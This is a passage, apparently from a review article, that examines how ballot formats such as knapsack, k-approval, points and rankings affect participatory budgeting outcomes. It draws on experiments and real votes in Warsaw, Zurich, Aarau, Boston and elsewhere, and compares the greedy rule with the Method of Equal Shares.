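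A later experiment in Warsaw found the same effect with a simpler rule. Szczupska (2025), in *Cost Considerations in Participatory Budgeting*, recruited 180 residents online in late 2020 and gave them 50 projects from earlier city votes, with a budget of 10 million złoty. Each person received both a knapsack ballot and a 10-approval ballot, in random order. People ticked more projects on the knapsack ballot (11.7 on average, against 9.0), but those projects cost less in total (9.1 million złoty, against 12.2 million).

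With the greedy rule, the knapsack ballots funded 21 projects and the 10-approval ballots funded ten, nine of which the knapsack ballots also funded. When Szczupska recounted the same ballots with a rule that orders projects by votes divided by cost, both formats funded the same 37 projects.

Szczupska acknowledges that the recount assumes people would have voted the same way under the new rule. The experiment also has no independent measure of utility, so whether 37 small projects are better than ten large ones may depend on whether one counts projects or money.

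### Why the city study can't settle the welfare question

Each participant in the city study used only one format, so there was no common record of how much everyone valued the projects. Fairstein and colleagues let the voters who used one format represent all the others, much as in the island study. They repeated the calculation using each of the six formats to measure value. For example, a project was worth the points it received from points voters, or one unit for each tick it received from knapsack voters.

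Neither rule produced higher welfare in every comparison. Welfare could depend heavily on the ballot format under the greedy rule, most clearly when it was measured from knapsack voters' ballots, but it was similar across all formats under the Method of Equal Shares.

The researchers warn that this is "at best a very coarse evaluation", because each measure rests on strong assumptions about what a ballot means. The knapsack measure counts projects regardless of cost, so it tends to favour sets with many cheap ones. It can also favour knapsack ballots, the format it comes from. If knapsack voters avoid expensive projects to save money, this affects both which projects their ballots select and the value those projects are given.

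Points avoid the assumption that all ticked projects are equally valuable, but the analysis of outcomes uses only participants who passed the recall questions, and points users failed most often. Those who passed may be more careful than average, or may have had clearer favourites that were easier to remember. This filter may therefore have made the randomly assigned groups less alike.

The paper also reports total welfare instead of the shortfall from the best affordable set, so its results don't translate into an efficiency loss. It recommends k-approval based on what voting was like for participants. Among these experiments, only the one with ten desert-island items provides efficiency losses.

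### Where the two studies agree and clash

In both studies, voters completed k-approval ballots fastest and full rankings by value for money slowest. Goel and colleagues, however, found that real voters needed less mental effort to compare projects by value for money than to fill in other ballots. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that this was because those voters compared only two projects at a time. Ten projects form 45 pairs, so comparing a few pairs takes far less work than ranking the whole list.

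The studies differ on how expressive voters find k-approval. Participants rated it joint last in the island experiment but first in the city experiment. A likely reason is that they had different things to compare it with. All the island participants who rated the ballots also divided 100 points among the ten items, half of them before voting. Someone who has just given water 30 points and a mirror 5 may find five identical ticks crude. The city participants used only one ballot. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that they may not have thought about alternatives, or may have mistaken ease of use for expressiveness.

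This would also explain why city voters rated k-approval as more expressive than points, even though a points ballot usually reveals which five projects a voter likes best. List length could also contribute, since half of the city lists had 20 projects, and ordering 20 projects is more tedious than ordering ten items for an island.

Later studies have tended to let each person try several ballots, as *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) did with six formats in Zurich. In Szczupska's experiment, 84% of those who gave feedback chose one of the two easiest ratings for the 10-approval ballot, compared with 63% for the knapsack ballot. Yet 46% wanted Warsaw to use knapsack ballots, while 28% preferred k-approval. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues had 27 students in Fribourg use both a ranking and a points ballot. The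 students rated how well they could express their preferences on a ten-point scale, giving the points ballot 7.63 and the ranking 6.06. The paper calls this difference significant, but the p-value is 0.15, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

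## What voters say after trying several ballots

In March 2023, 180 students in Zurich voted on the same list of projects using six different ballots in turn, then said which ballot they would recommend to a city. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) ran this study, reported in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, to make a comparison that the invented-city experiment couldn't provide. They also chose formats closer to real city ballots, which rarely require voters to rank 20 projects or divide 100 points.

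The imaginary budget was 60,000 francs, and most of the 24 projects came from a real Zurich vote in 2022. Each of four districts had two projects in each of three categories (transport, culture and nature), one costing 5,000 francs and the other 10,000. The table lists the ballots in the order everyone used them. Joint places mean the ratings did not differ significantly, and a lower figure in the last column means a stronger recommendation.

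| Ballot | Projects supported, on average | Ease of use | How well it captured preferences | Average place in recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick any number | 10.6 | 1st | 6th | 4.93 |
| Tick five | 5.0 | joint 2nd | joint 4th | 3.93 |
| Divide 5 points | 3.5 | 6th | joint 4th | 4.38 |
| Divide 10 points | 5.2 | joint 4th | 3rd | 3.11 |
| Rank five | 5.0 | joint 2nd | joint 1st | 2.31 |
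| Divide 10 points among the five ranked projects | 4.7 | joint 4th | joint 1st | 2.36 |

### The same voters, with more or less support to give

How many projects people support depends heavily on the ballot. With free ticks, 44% of the students supported the average project, but with five points only 15% did. This matters under the Method of Equal Shares, where only a project's supporters pay for it. Each student would start with 333 francs. With five points, the average project's supporters, about 26 students, would have less than 9,000 francs between them. They couldn't pay for a 10,000-franc project until the completion step raised everyone's share. With free ticks, about 80 supporters could pay for it at 125 francs each.

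The ballot also affects how strongly a voter appears to favour one project over another. One typical participant, a student, liked some bike lanes best and a multicultural festival second. With no limit on ticks, the student ticked eight projects, so the bike lanes got 13% of the student's vote. Their share rose to 20% with five ticks, 33% with a ranking (which gave 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points) and 40% on all three points ballots. With five points to give, the student gave one each to the festival and a plan for more night buses. With ten, the student gave the festival three and the buses one.

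Support for local projects varied in the same way. On average, students gave the district they said they felt most connected to 37% of their free ticks but 53% of their five points. An even spread across districts would have been 25%.

The study also suggests that the ten-point ballot comes closest to capturing what people value. Participants saw two outcomes of a simulated vote on the same 24 projects, one from the greedy rule and one from the Method of Equal Shares, and rated their satisfaction with each. Yang and colleagues compared these ratings with the money each outcome spent on projects the participant had supported, weighted by points or ranks where the ballot had them. For the greedy outcome, the correlation was 0.26 when they measured support by free ticks and 0.49 when they used ten points. For the Equal Shares outcome, it was −0.04 and 0.33. The other ballots fell in between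 for both outcomes.

Free ticks may predict satisfaction poorly because someone who ticks 18 projects gets a high total almost whatever the city funds. The ranking of five, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.27, did nearly as well as the ten points, and with 180 people the differences between the two could be due to chance. The comparison is still useful because it checks ballots against satisfaction rather than against another ballot.

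Only 73 of the 180 students picked the same five projects when they ticked five and when they ranked five, three ballots later. Another 66 changed just one project. Much of the switching probably reflects near-ties around fifth place, where swapping one project for another matters little to the voter. But it makes the theory's assumption that voters have fixed, exact utilities look optimistic, even for a list of 24 projects.

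### What they recommended, and why

In Yang and colleagues' test, ranking five projects finished 0.05 of a place ahead of dividing ten points among five chosen projects (p = 0.79). This doesn't support their introduction, which calls ranking five projects "a clear favourite". Both ballots finished well ahead of dividing ten points freely, which beat ticking five projects.

Free ticks came last, although students found them the easiest to use. Across all the ratings, a ballot rated one step higher for capturing a student's preferences was recommended about 0.9 places higher. Ease of use made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for that rating.

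In written comments, students who put free ticks last mostly complained that they couldn't show priorities (105 comments) or that the choice was overwhelming (38). Those who put five points last mostly said they had too few points to express what they wanted. Supporters of the ranking found it clear and easy, while supporters of ten points among five projects liked being able to show finer differences. Both groups also liked having to narrow the list first. The students seem to have wanted a ballot that limited the number of projects but let them say more about the ones they chose.

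All the students used the ballots in the same order, which weakens these results. From best to worst, the recommended ballots were the fifth, sixth, fourth, second, third and first they had used, almost the reverse of that order. Yang and colleagues answer that students didn't find the later ballots easier, so practice alone is an unlikely explanation. But people may also feel that a ballot captures their preferences better after they have thought about the same list four or five times. The last ballot also had an advantage because it showed only the five projects each student had just ranked, whereas voters in a city would have to find those five themselves. The written comments suggest that the complaints about free ticks were real, but a study with a random order could easily produce a different ranking among the other formats.

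The payment is a smaller worry, because it seems to have had little effect on how students voted. Besides a fixed fee, each student could earn up to 20 francs, depending on how much money went to the projects they had selected. This rewarded choosing expensive projects and likely winners and, on the free ballot, selecting every project. But students rated both cost and the chance of winning at about 2 out of 5 for importance, and expensive projects didn't get systematically more votes.

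The sample may matter more. All the participants were university students, who are probably more comfortable than most residents with sliders that must add up to ten. Of these students, 164 had never heard of participatory budgeting.

### How much the winners changed

Yang and colleagues applied four counting rules to the votes, at nine budgets from 10,000 to 50,000 francs. For each pair of ballots, they counted the projects that won with one ballot and lost with the other, so swapping one project for another adds two to the count.

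| Rule | Average number of projects with a different result |
|---|---|
| Greedy, in order of votes | 1.69 |
| Greedy, in order of votes divided by cost | 1.79 |
| Method of Equal Shares, value proportional to cost | 1.13 |
| Method of Equal Shares, value independent of cost | 1.24 |

Under the usual greedy rule, changing the ballot therefore replaced a little less than one project on average. This is modest but not trivial, because a budget of 30,000 francs, the middle of the range, pays for only three to six projects. Free ticks produced the most distinct set of winners, while the winners changed little among the other five ballots. Changing the rule affected the outcome more than changing the ballot did.

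In the invented-city experiment, the winners under the greedy rule usually did depend on the ballot. This may be partly because different people used each ballot there, whereas in Zurich the same 180 people used all six. The Zurich ballots were also more alike. All except free ticks recorded roughly a voter's top five, and the last two used the same five by design. Voters weren't asked to weigh cost on any of the Zurich ballots, so that study can't show what would happen if a city switched to knapsack ballots or a ranking by value for money.

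Fairstein and colleagues left open whether the Method of Equal Shares would still give steadier results if more expensive projects counted as more valuable. It did in the Zurich figures, but this was an easy test because there were only two price levels.

### Why a popular ballot may not fund better projects

Voters judge a ballot by how well it records their own preferences, but welfare depends on how the rule combines everyone's ballots. In Zurich, five of the six ballots distributed total support across projects in much the same way. A city could please most of its voters by switching from five ticks to a ranking and still fund nearly the same projects. Yang and colleagues note that this similarity makes five ticks attractive, since that ballot is easy to use and explain, but they recommend the more expressive formats for voters' sake.

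The rule for counting a ballot can also misrepresent voters' preferences, even when they like the ballot. The student who preferred the bike lanes divided ten points as 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the third choice got 10% of the support. The ranking gave that project 3 of 15 points, or 20%. The same kind of error lost 38% of the welfare in the neighbourhood with four projects, even though every voter there might have been happy with the ballot. On the desert island, too, the format that voters rated as most expressive lost the most welfare.

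Acceptance can still affect welfare indirectly. Residents who dislike a ballot may stay at home or fill it in carelessly, and either would give the city worse information. In nine of the Zurich comments, participants worried that free ticks encourage thoughtless voting. The study can't measure any effect on turnout, because its participants had already agreed to complete every ballot. But when two formats lead to nearly the same projects, it is sensible to choose the one voters prefer.

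### Ten points in Aarau

The Swiss city of Aarau used early results from Zurich to design its first participatory budget. In June 2023, 1,703 people voted on 33 projects with a budget of 50,000 francs. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects, and the city counted the points with the Method of Equal Shares. Stadt Aarau's *Abschlussbericht zur Stadtidee 2023* (2024), the city's final report, describes the aim as making participation as accessible and inclusive as possible. The city chose the ten-point ballot for this purpose, although the Zurich students had found dividing ten points harder than ticking five projects.

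Pournaras (2025) explains in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that voters had to give points to at least three projects so that they couldn't put them all on one. They could still give eight points to a favourite and one each to two others, but few did. The three-project minimum loses little information unless a voter cares about almost nothing but one project. The two minority voters in the neighbourhood example, who valued D at 80 of their 100 units, could have given it eight points. If the other three had divided theirs 3, 3, 2 and 2, the greedy rule would have funded D and B, the best affordable set.

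Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, compared the points with the answers of 73 voters who were shown random pairs of projects and asked which they preferred. The project with the most points also won the most pairs, but the next three in the pairwise order were not among the top five in the city's vote. The researchers attributed this to the random choice of pairs, and the data are thin, with 1,682 answers spread over 528 possible pairs. The two questions also measure different things, because a project that most people mildly prefer to its rivals can win many pairs but collect few points if it is nobody's favourite.

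Aarau's best-known result is that it funded 17 projects under the Method of Equal Shares, whereas the greedy rule would have funded seven. Both figures come from the same points ballots, so the difference is due to the rule, and we can learn little about the ballot from it. The share of surveyed voters who preferred the Method of Equal Shares also rose from 54% before the vote to 80% afterwards, but this preference concerns the rule rather than the ballot.

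Voters who agreed that the ten-point ballot had captured their preferences were more likely to switch their support to the Method of Equal Shares after the vote. Pournaras and colleagues describe this and similar links as causal, but they come from a model that predicts some survey answers from others. People who enjoyed the whole process may simply have approved of both the ballot and the counting method.

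### When a vote is also a judgement

Asking whether a ballot captures a voter's preferences assumes that the voter is trying to express them. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, argue that people who vote on public money also act as evaluators, who consider what would be good for the community. For example, a resident might give points to a festival for newcomers without intending to go.

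This makes welfare harder to measure. If the newcomers give the festival points because they would enjoy it, and other residents give it points because the newcomers would enjoy it, adding up the points counts the newcomers' enjoyment twice. A more precise ballot wouldn't help, because the points would still mix the two motives.

Yang and Scheurer tried to separate them in the 2025 Kultur Komitee in Winterthur, a panel of residents drawn by lot that distributes a foundation's money to cultural projects. The 38 members cast individual point votes on 121 proposals and assessed the proposals in small groups against eight aims the panel had chosen, such as inclusion. An extended version of the Method of Equal Shares gave virtual money to both the individuals and the groups. The panel funded 43 projects for 378,901 francs.

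Separate votes show how much of a project's support came from individuals and how much from the groups' assessments. The separation is incomplete, however, because members voted individually after two rounds of group discussion, and by then their own preferences may well have reflected what they had heard about other people's.

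## What real elections show

Cities rarely let researchers give different official ballots to different residents, so most field evidence comes from research ballots that people fill in after casting their official vote. The voters are real residents choosing among real projects, but nobody records how much they value each project. These studies can show that the ballot format changes which projects win, but not which set of winners gives residents more welfare.

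### Cheaper winners on knapsack ballots

For *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, Goel and colleagues added research ballots to official k-approval votes in Boston, Cambridge, Vallejo and two New York districts. In Boston and Cambridge in 2015, each voter was equally likely to get a knapsack ballot or a few pairs of projects to compare. All research ballots in New York were knapsack ballots, and all those in Vallejo used pairs. The table gives the average cost of a winning project as a share of the budget.

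| Election | k-approval winners | Knapsack winners |
|---|---|---|
| New York, District 5 | 18% | 14% |
| New York, District 8 | 20% | 12% |
| Boston 2015 | 27% | 18% |
| Cambridge 2015 | 15% | 10% |

The knapsack winners cost about 30% less on average. With Boston's budget of $1 million, the average winner would cost $180,000 instead of $270,000, so the budget would fund five or six projects instead of three or four.

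The knapsack voters were volunteers, however. In Boston, only 7% of voters completed the knapsack research ballot, and in Cambridge 30% did. People willing to vote a second time may have different preferences from other voters.

The knapsack ballot took little extra time, though voters had already read the list of projects for the official ballot. In Boston in 2015, the median voter took 61 seconds to tick four of ten projects and then 70 seconds to fill in the knapsack ballot. In Cambridge, voters took 213 seconds on the official ballot, which had 23 projects, and then 115 seconds on the knapsack ballot.

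Boston's 2016 vote, open to people aged 12 to 25, gives a fairer measure of how long knapsack voting takes, because the knapsack ballot was the official one and voters saw it first. They took a median of 86 seconds to vote on ten projects, 25 seconds longer than 4-approval voters took the year before.

A knapsack ballot is tedious on paper because voters have to do the sums themselves. According to Goel and colleagues, only about a tenth of the 2016 voters used the on-screen version. The rest ranked four projects by value for money on a paper ballot. When the researchers converted those rankings into knapsack votes, they got exactly the same outcome as from the on-screen ballots.

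### Agreement with pairwise comparisons

Goel and colleagues also looked for a standard by which to judge the two sets of winners. They showed voters random pairs of projects and asked which gave "a higher benefit to the community per dollar spent". They then scored each winning set S by how well it agreed with the answers:

score(S) = [sum over funded j and unfunded k of cⱼ × cₖ × (n(j, k) − n(k, j))] ÷ [C × (M − C)]

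Here cⱼ is the cost of project j, C is the total cost of the funded projects, M is the total cost of the whole list, and n(j, k) is the number of voters who chose j over k. Suppose someone picks one dollar at random from the funded projects and another from the rejected ones. The score, expressed as a share of voters, is the share who prefer the funded dollar's project minus the share who prefer the rejected dollar's project, averaged over all such picks.

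In Cambridge, the knapsack winners scored 0.40 and the k-approval winners 0.30, which means 70% and 65% of answers favoured the funded project. In Boston the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, but each has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is weak evidence. The Cambridge standard errors are about 0.02, so chance is a much less likely explanation there.

Even a clear difference on this test wouldn't show that knapsack ballots lose less welfare. The question requires people to weigh benefit against cost, as a knapsack ballot does but a k-approval ballot doesn't. The score also reflects how many voters prefer one project to another, but not how strongly.

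The neighbourhood with four projects shows how much this can matter. If all five voters had compared every pair by value for money, the possible outcomes would have scored as follows.

| Funded | Agreement score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.60 | 184 |
| B and D | 0.28 | 324 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 200 |

Funding B and C gives the highest score but the lowest welfare of the three options. Three residents slightly prefer B and C to D per dollar, and their answers outweigh those of the two residents for whom D is worth 80 of their 100 units.

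Goel and colleagues describe their score as a possible measure of social welfare, but they do not claim that knapsack voting is better for society. They suggest that researchers could compare the outcomes by their long-term value to society, which would mean studying the projects after the city has built them.

### The same voters on two ballots

In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel address the problem of volunteers by comparing two ballots from the same person. Their data come from elections on the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform since 2014. The published *Participatory Budgeting Preferences Data Set* covers 125 elections, 1,499 projects and about 125,000 anonymised voters.

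The paper uses 124 official ballots (79 k-approval, 32 knapsack and 13 ranking) and 38 research ballots (18 knapsack, 18 ranking and two k-approval). On the ranking ballots, voters rank a few options by value for money, although organisers often simplify the instruction to "preference".

People might fill in a research ballot carelessly, since it has no effect on the result. To check this, Gelauff and Goel measured how many dollars each voter's official ballot had in common with their own research ballot and with everyone else's. In most elections, the median voter's own research ballot matched their official ballot at least as closely as any other voter's research ballot did. The research ballots were therefore far from random, though some voters may still have taken less care over them.

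In 17 elections, enough people filled in both a k-approval and a knapsack ballot to compare the two. The average project they chose cost more under k-approval, by 4.1% of the city's budget. The difference was statistically significant in 13 elections, and significant in the opposite direction in two others. In individual elections, the average project chosen under k-approval ranged from 1.8% of the budget cheaper to 14.1% more expensive.

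For the most expensive project on each ballot, the average difference in cost between k-approval and knapsack was only 0.4% of the budget. That project cost significantly more under k-approval in five elections and under knapsack in another five.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold. The budget is 1 million dollars, and on a 4-approval ballot a voter ticks projects costing 400,000, 300,000, 300,000 and 200,000. These total 1.2 million, so on a knapsack ballot the voter drops one of the 300,000-dollar projects and spends the leftover 100,000 on two small ones, costing 60,000 and 40,000. The average cost falls from 300,000 to 200,000, but the most expensive project stays the same. Gelauff and Goel favour an explanation of this kind, in which voters choose their expensive favourites first and then have only enough left for cheap projects.

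If that is right, a knapsack ballot may do little to test whether an expensive favourite is worth its price, and may mostly add ticks for small projects that would otherwise have received none. The city learns more about those projects, but a voter who ticks one to use up the leftover budget may get very little utility from it.

Voters filled in the k-approval ballot first in 16 of the 17 elections. The exception had the largest difference for the most expensive project, 9% of the budget. One election isn't enough to show that the order caused this, but voters who have just ticked their favourites may be reluctant to change them.

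### Is it the screen or the limit?

A knapsack ballot differs from a k-approval ballot in two ways. Its screen shows a bar with the money spent so far, which may make voters think harder about cost. Its budget limit also rules out some combinations of projects, even for a voter who ignores cost.

Gelauff and Goel use rankings to separate the two. Suppose the budget is 100 and a voter ranks a library costing 60, a pool costing 50, a bench costing 10 and some trees costing 20, in that order. To infer a 3-approval ballot, the researchers take the top three projects (the library, the pool and the bench). To infer a knapsack ballot, they go down the ranking and add each project that still fits the budget, which gives the library, the bench and the trees. The average project cost is 40 on the first ballot and 30 on the second, although the voter's preferences and the screen were the same for both.

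Comparing the two inferred ballots therefore isolates the effect of the limit, and comparing a real knapsack ballot with the one inferred from the same person's ranking isolates that of the screen. A positive figure in the table means that the projects on the first ballot cost a larger share of the budget.

| First ballot | Second ballot | What differs | Elections | Average project | Dearest project |
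|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-approval | Knapsack | Screen and limit | 17 | +4.1% | +0.4% |
| Knapsack | Knapsack inferred from ranking | Screen | 8 | −2.0% | +0.2% |
| 4-approval inferred from ranking | Knapsack inferred from ranking | Limit | 31 | +1.6% | +1.7% |
| k-approval | k-approval inferred from ranking | Being asked to rank | 11 | +0.5% | +1.2% |

The screen and the limit both seem to push voters towards cheaper projects, by similar amounts. But the estimate for the screen depends heavily on one election, where the difference was 9% of the budget. The average for the other seven is about 1%.

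The effect of the limit is also less regular than the paper suggests. Gelauff and Goel write that the average cost was significantly higher under 4-approval "in nearly all elections", but their table shows this in 18 of 31. In five, there was no difference, probably because all the projects that people had ranked fit within the budget.

The figures for the most expensive project suggest that voters don't simply work down a list. To infer a ballot, the researchers apply the budget limit mechanically, so an expensive project drops out if the higher-ranked ones leave too little money for it. When they looked only at voters' top three projects by cost, more voters chose costlier projects on the knapsack screen than on the inferred ballot in seven of the eight elections with real knapsack ballots. Some people may give up two or three modest projects to keep a big one. Gelauff and Goel offer a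 similar explanation but say that interviews or surveys are needed to confirm it.

### The same rankings, counted in different ways

The 31 sets of rankings also show how much the counting method matters when the ballots are identical. Gelauff and Goel counted each set in 12 ways and measured how similar the resulting budgets were, using the same scale from 0 to 1 on which the budgets from one tick and five ticks scored 0.76. Two budgets that each fund four projects of equal cost, three of them shared, would score 0.75. Moving from one tick to five therefore changes the outcome about as much as replacing one project in four.

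Borda scoring has several variants for short rankings, because someone has to decide what an unranked project gets. One variant gives it the average of the remaining scores and another gives it nothing. A third gives nothing to unranked projects and 1 point to the last project the voter ranked, however long the list is. These choices hardly matter, since every pair of variants scored at least 0.90. (The paper's text says 0.92, but a few pairs in its table are slightly lower.)

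Counting the top three places as ticks produced nearly the same budgets as full Borda scoring, with a similarity of 0.97 or 0.98. In these elections, how people ordered their top few projects made little difference to the result. That fits the Zurich experiment, where ranking five projects and ticking five led to similar winners.

Turning the rankings into knapsack votes made more difference. The resulting budgets had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.88 with those from three ticks, four ticks and the Borda variants, and 0.71 with those from a single tick. The treatment of a project that doesn't fit also mattered, as funding part of it and skipping it produced budgets with a similarity of only 0.81.

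The similarity scores measure only where the money goes. A small change in the budget can still change welfare a lot, because the project that drops out may be the one that a few residents badly need.

The recounts also cast some doubt on the size of the cost effect. When Gelauff and Goel counted the same rankings as 4-approval ballots and as knapsack ballots, the average winning project cost only 3% more under 4-approval, though the most expensive winner cost 19% more. In the earlier field comparisons, k-approval winners had cost between 29% and 67% more than knapsack winners. The elections were different, but another likely reason for the gap is that people who rank by value for money have already taken cost into account, so the ticks inferred from their rankings may favour cheaper projects than ticks on an actual approval ballot would.

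### Time and abandoned ballots

Organisers told Gelauff and Goel that they chose k-approval because it seemed easy for voters. Across 121 official ballots, the researchers estimated how ballot design affected the median time voters took and the share who left before finishing.

Each extra project on the list added about 2.6 seconds to voting time, and each extra project voters could select added 4.7 seconds. Knapsack ballots took about 13 seconds longer than k-approval ballots of the same size, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Longer lists and longer descriptions didn't lead more people to give up.

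Knapsack ballots were the only design feature with a clear link to abandonment. Their abandonment rate was an estimated four or so percentage points higher than that of k-approval ballots. This could affect welfare if the people who leave, such as residents who find an online budget hard to use, have different needs from those who stay.

The cause is uncertain, because cities that choose an unusual ballot may also recruit voters differently. In a few elections, the platform randomly assigned people to one of two research ballots after the same official vote. Fewer people abandoned the knapsack ballot than the ranking ballot, even though the knapsack ballot took longer. But the ranking ballot always followed a k-approval ballot that looked much like it, so some people may have thought they were seeing the same page again. Gelauff and Goel call the evidence inconclusive.

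### When the ballot changes the list of projects

Warsaw switched its official citywide ballot from knapsack voting in 2018 and 2019 to k-approval in 2020 and 2021. This change was a more realistic test than any research ballot. Szczupska found that the city funded more projects, at lower cost, in the knapsack years.

The city made many other changes at the same time. In 2018 it held 92 separate votes, many for small parts of a district. From 2020 it held 19, one for each of the 18 districts and one for the whole city. The lists of projects grew, often to more than 100. The average project cost about 95,000 złoty in the earlier votes, then about 150,000 in the district votes and 750,000 in the city-wide vote. Projects too expensive for a small neighbourhood's budget could now compete, so the winners would probably have become more expensive under either ballot. Szczupska's online experiment,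 which gave the same people both ballots, is better evidence that the ballot format itself has an effect.

The ballot can also influence what people propose. *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis* compares Warsaw, where residents can tick many projects, with Wrocław, where they can vote for one local and one city-wide project. In its data, single-vote ballots appear to discourage small, cheap proposals. A set of benches may be many people's fifth choice but nobody's first, so its proposer has little reason to submit it. The comparison covers only two cities, so other local differences could also be responsible.

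In Aarau, the average proposal cost 14% of the budget, about half the share of a typical project in 345 earlier elections elsewhere. Pournaras and colleagues attribute the difference to the Method of Equal Shares, under which an expensive project needs broad support. But Aarau was a single city with a small budget, and it also used a ten-point ballot, so the comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the ballot's.

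The welfare ratio does not measure effects of this kind, because it compares the funded projects with the best affordable set from the list voters saw. A single-vote ballot could select the best set from its list and still leave residents worse off, if a different ballot would have attracted better proposals.

### Millions of votes, but one ballot each

The largest collection of real votes is Pabulib, which Stolicki, Szufa and Talmon founded in 2020. At the latest count, it holds 1,987 files from 30 cities, with 37,522 projects and nearly 8.5 million vote records. Each file gives the budget, the projects' costs and the votes. According to *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), the votes can be approvals, rankings, scores, or points divided from a fixed total, and some files also record voters' age and sex.

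The archive is less useful for comparing ballots than its size suggests. Częstochowa residents divide ten points and Wrocław residents cast a single vote, but they are different people choosing from different lists of projects. Researchers can recount the Częstochowa votes under another rule, but they can't observe which projects the same residents would have ticked on an approval ballot. To convert points into ticks, researchers have to assume how many projects each person would have supported, and the recounts of the Stanford rankings show how much that number matters.

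Most work with the archive therefore studies counting rules. Pabulib's *Citations* page lists 73 publications that cite its 2023 paper, and most of the titles concern rules, fairness or the behaviour of people who propose projects. *Bridging in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), a recent example, examines 338 approval elections with at most 13 projects and 10,000 voters each. Each extra project doubles the number of possible sets, so the limit on projects makes it feasible to check every affordable set and find the one with the most ticks, instead of relying on the greedy rule.

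Szczupska's 2025 paper is an exception because it compares ballot formats, but it measures welfare by counting funded projects. This tends to favour knapsack ballots, which produce many cheap projects.

Gelauff and Goel call for more research ballots in real votes, with voters assigned to them at random. To get the missing measure of value, a city could ask a random sample of residents, after the official vote, to divide 100 points among the same projects. Their answers could then be used to estimate the welfare of the winners under each format. The desert-island experiment used the same method, but here the voters would be residents who have to live with the result. They would also have little reason to exaggerate, because the points wouldn't count. The Stanford platform already offers a points ballot, but *Rank, Pack, or Approve* reports only one election in which voters filled in both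 a k-approval ballot and a points ballot. It uses that data only to check that each person's two ballots match.
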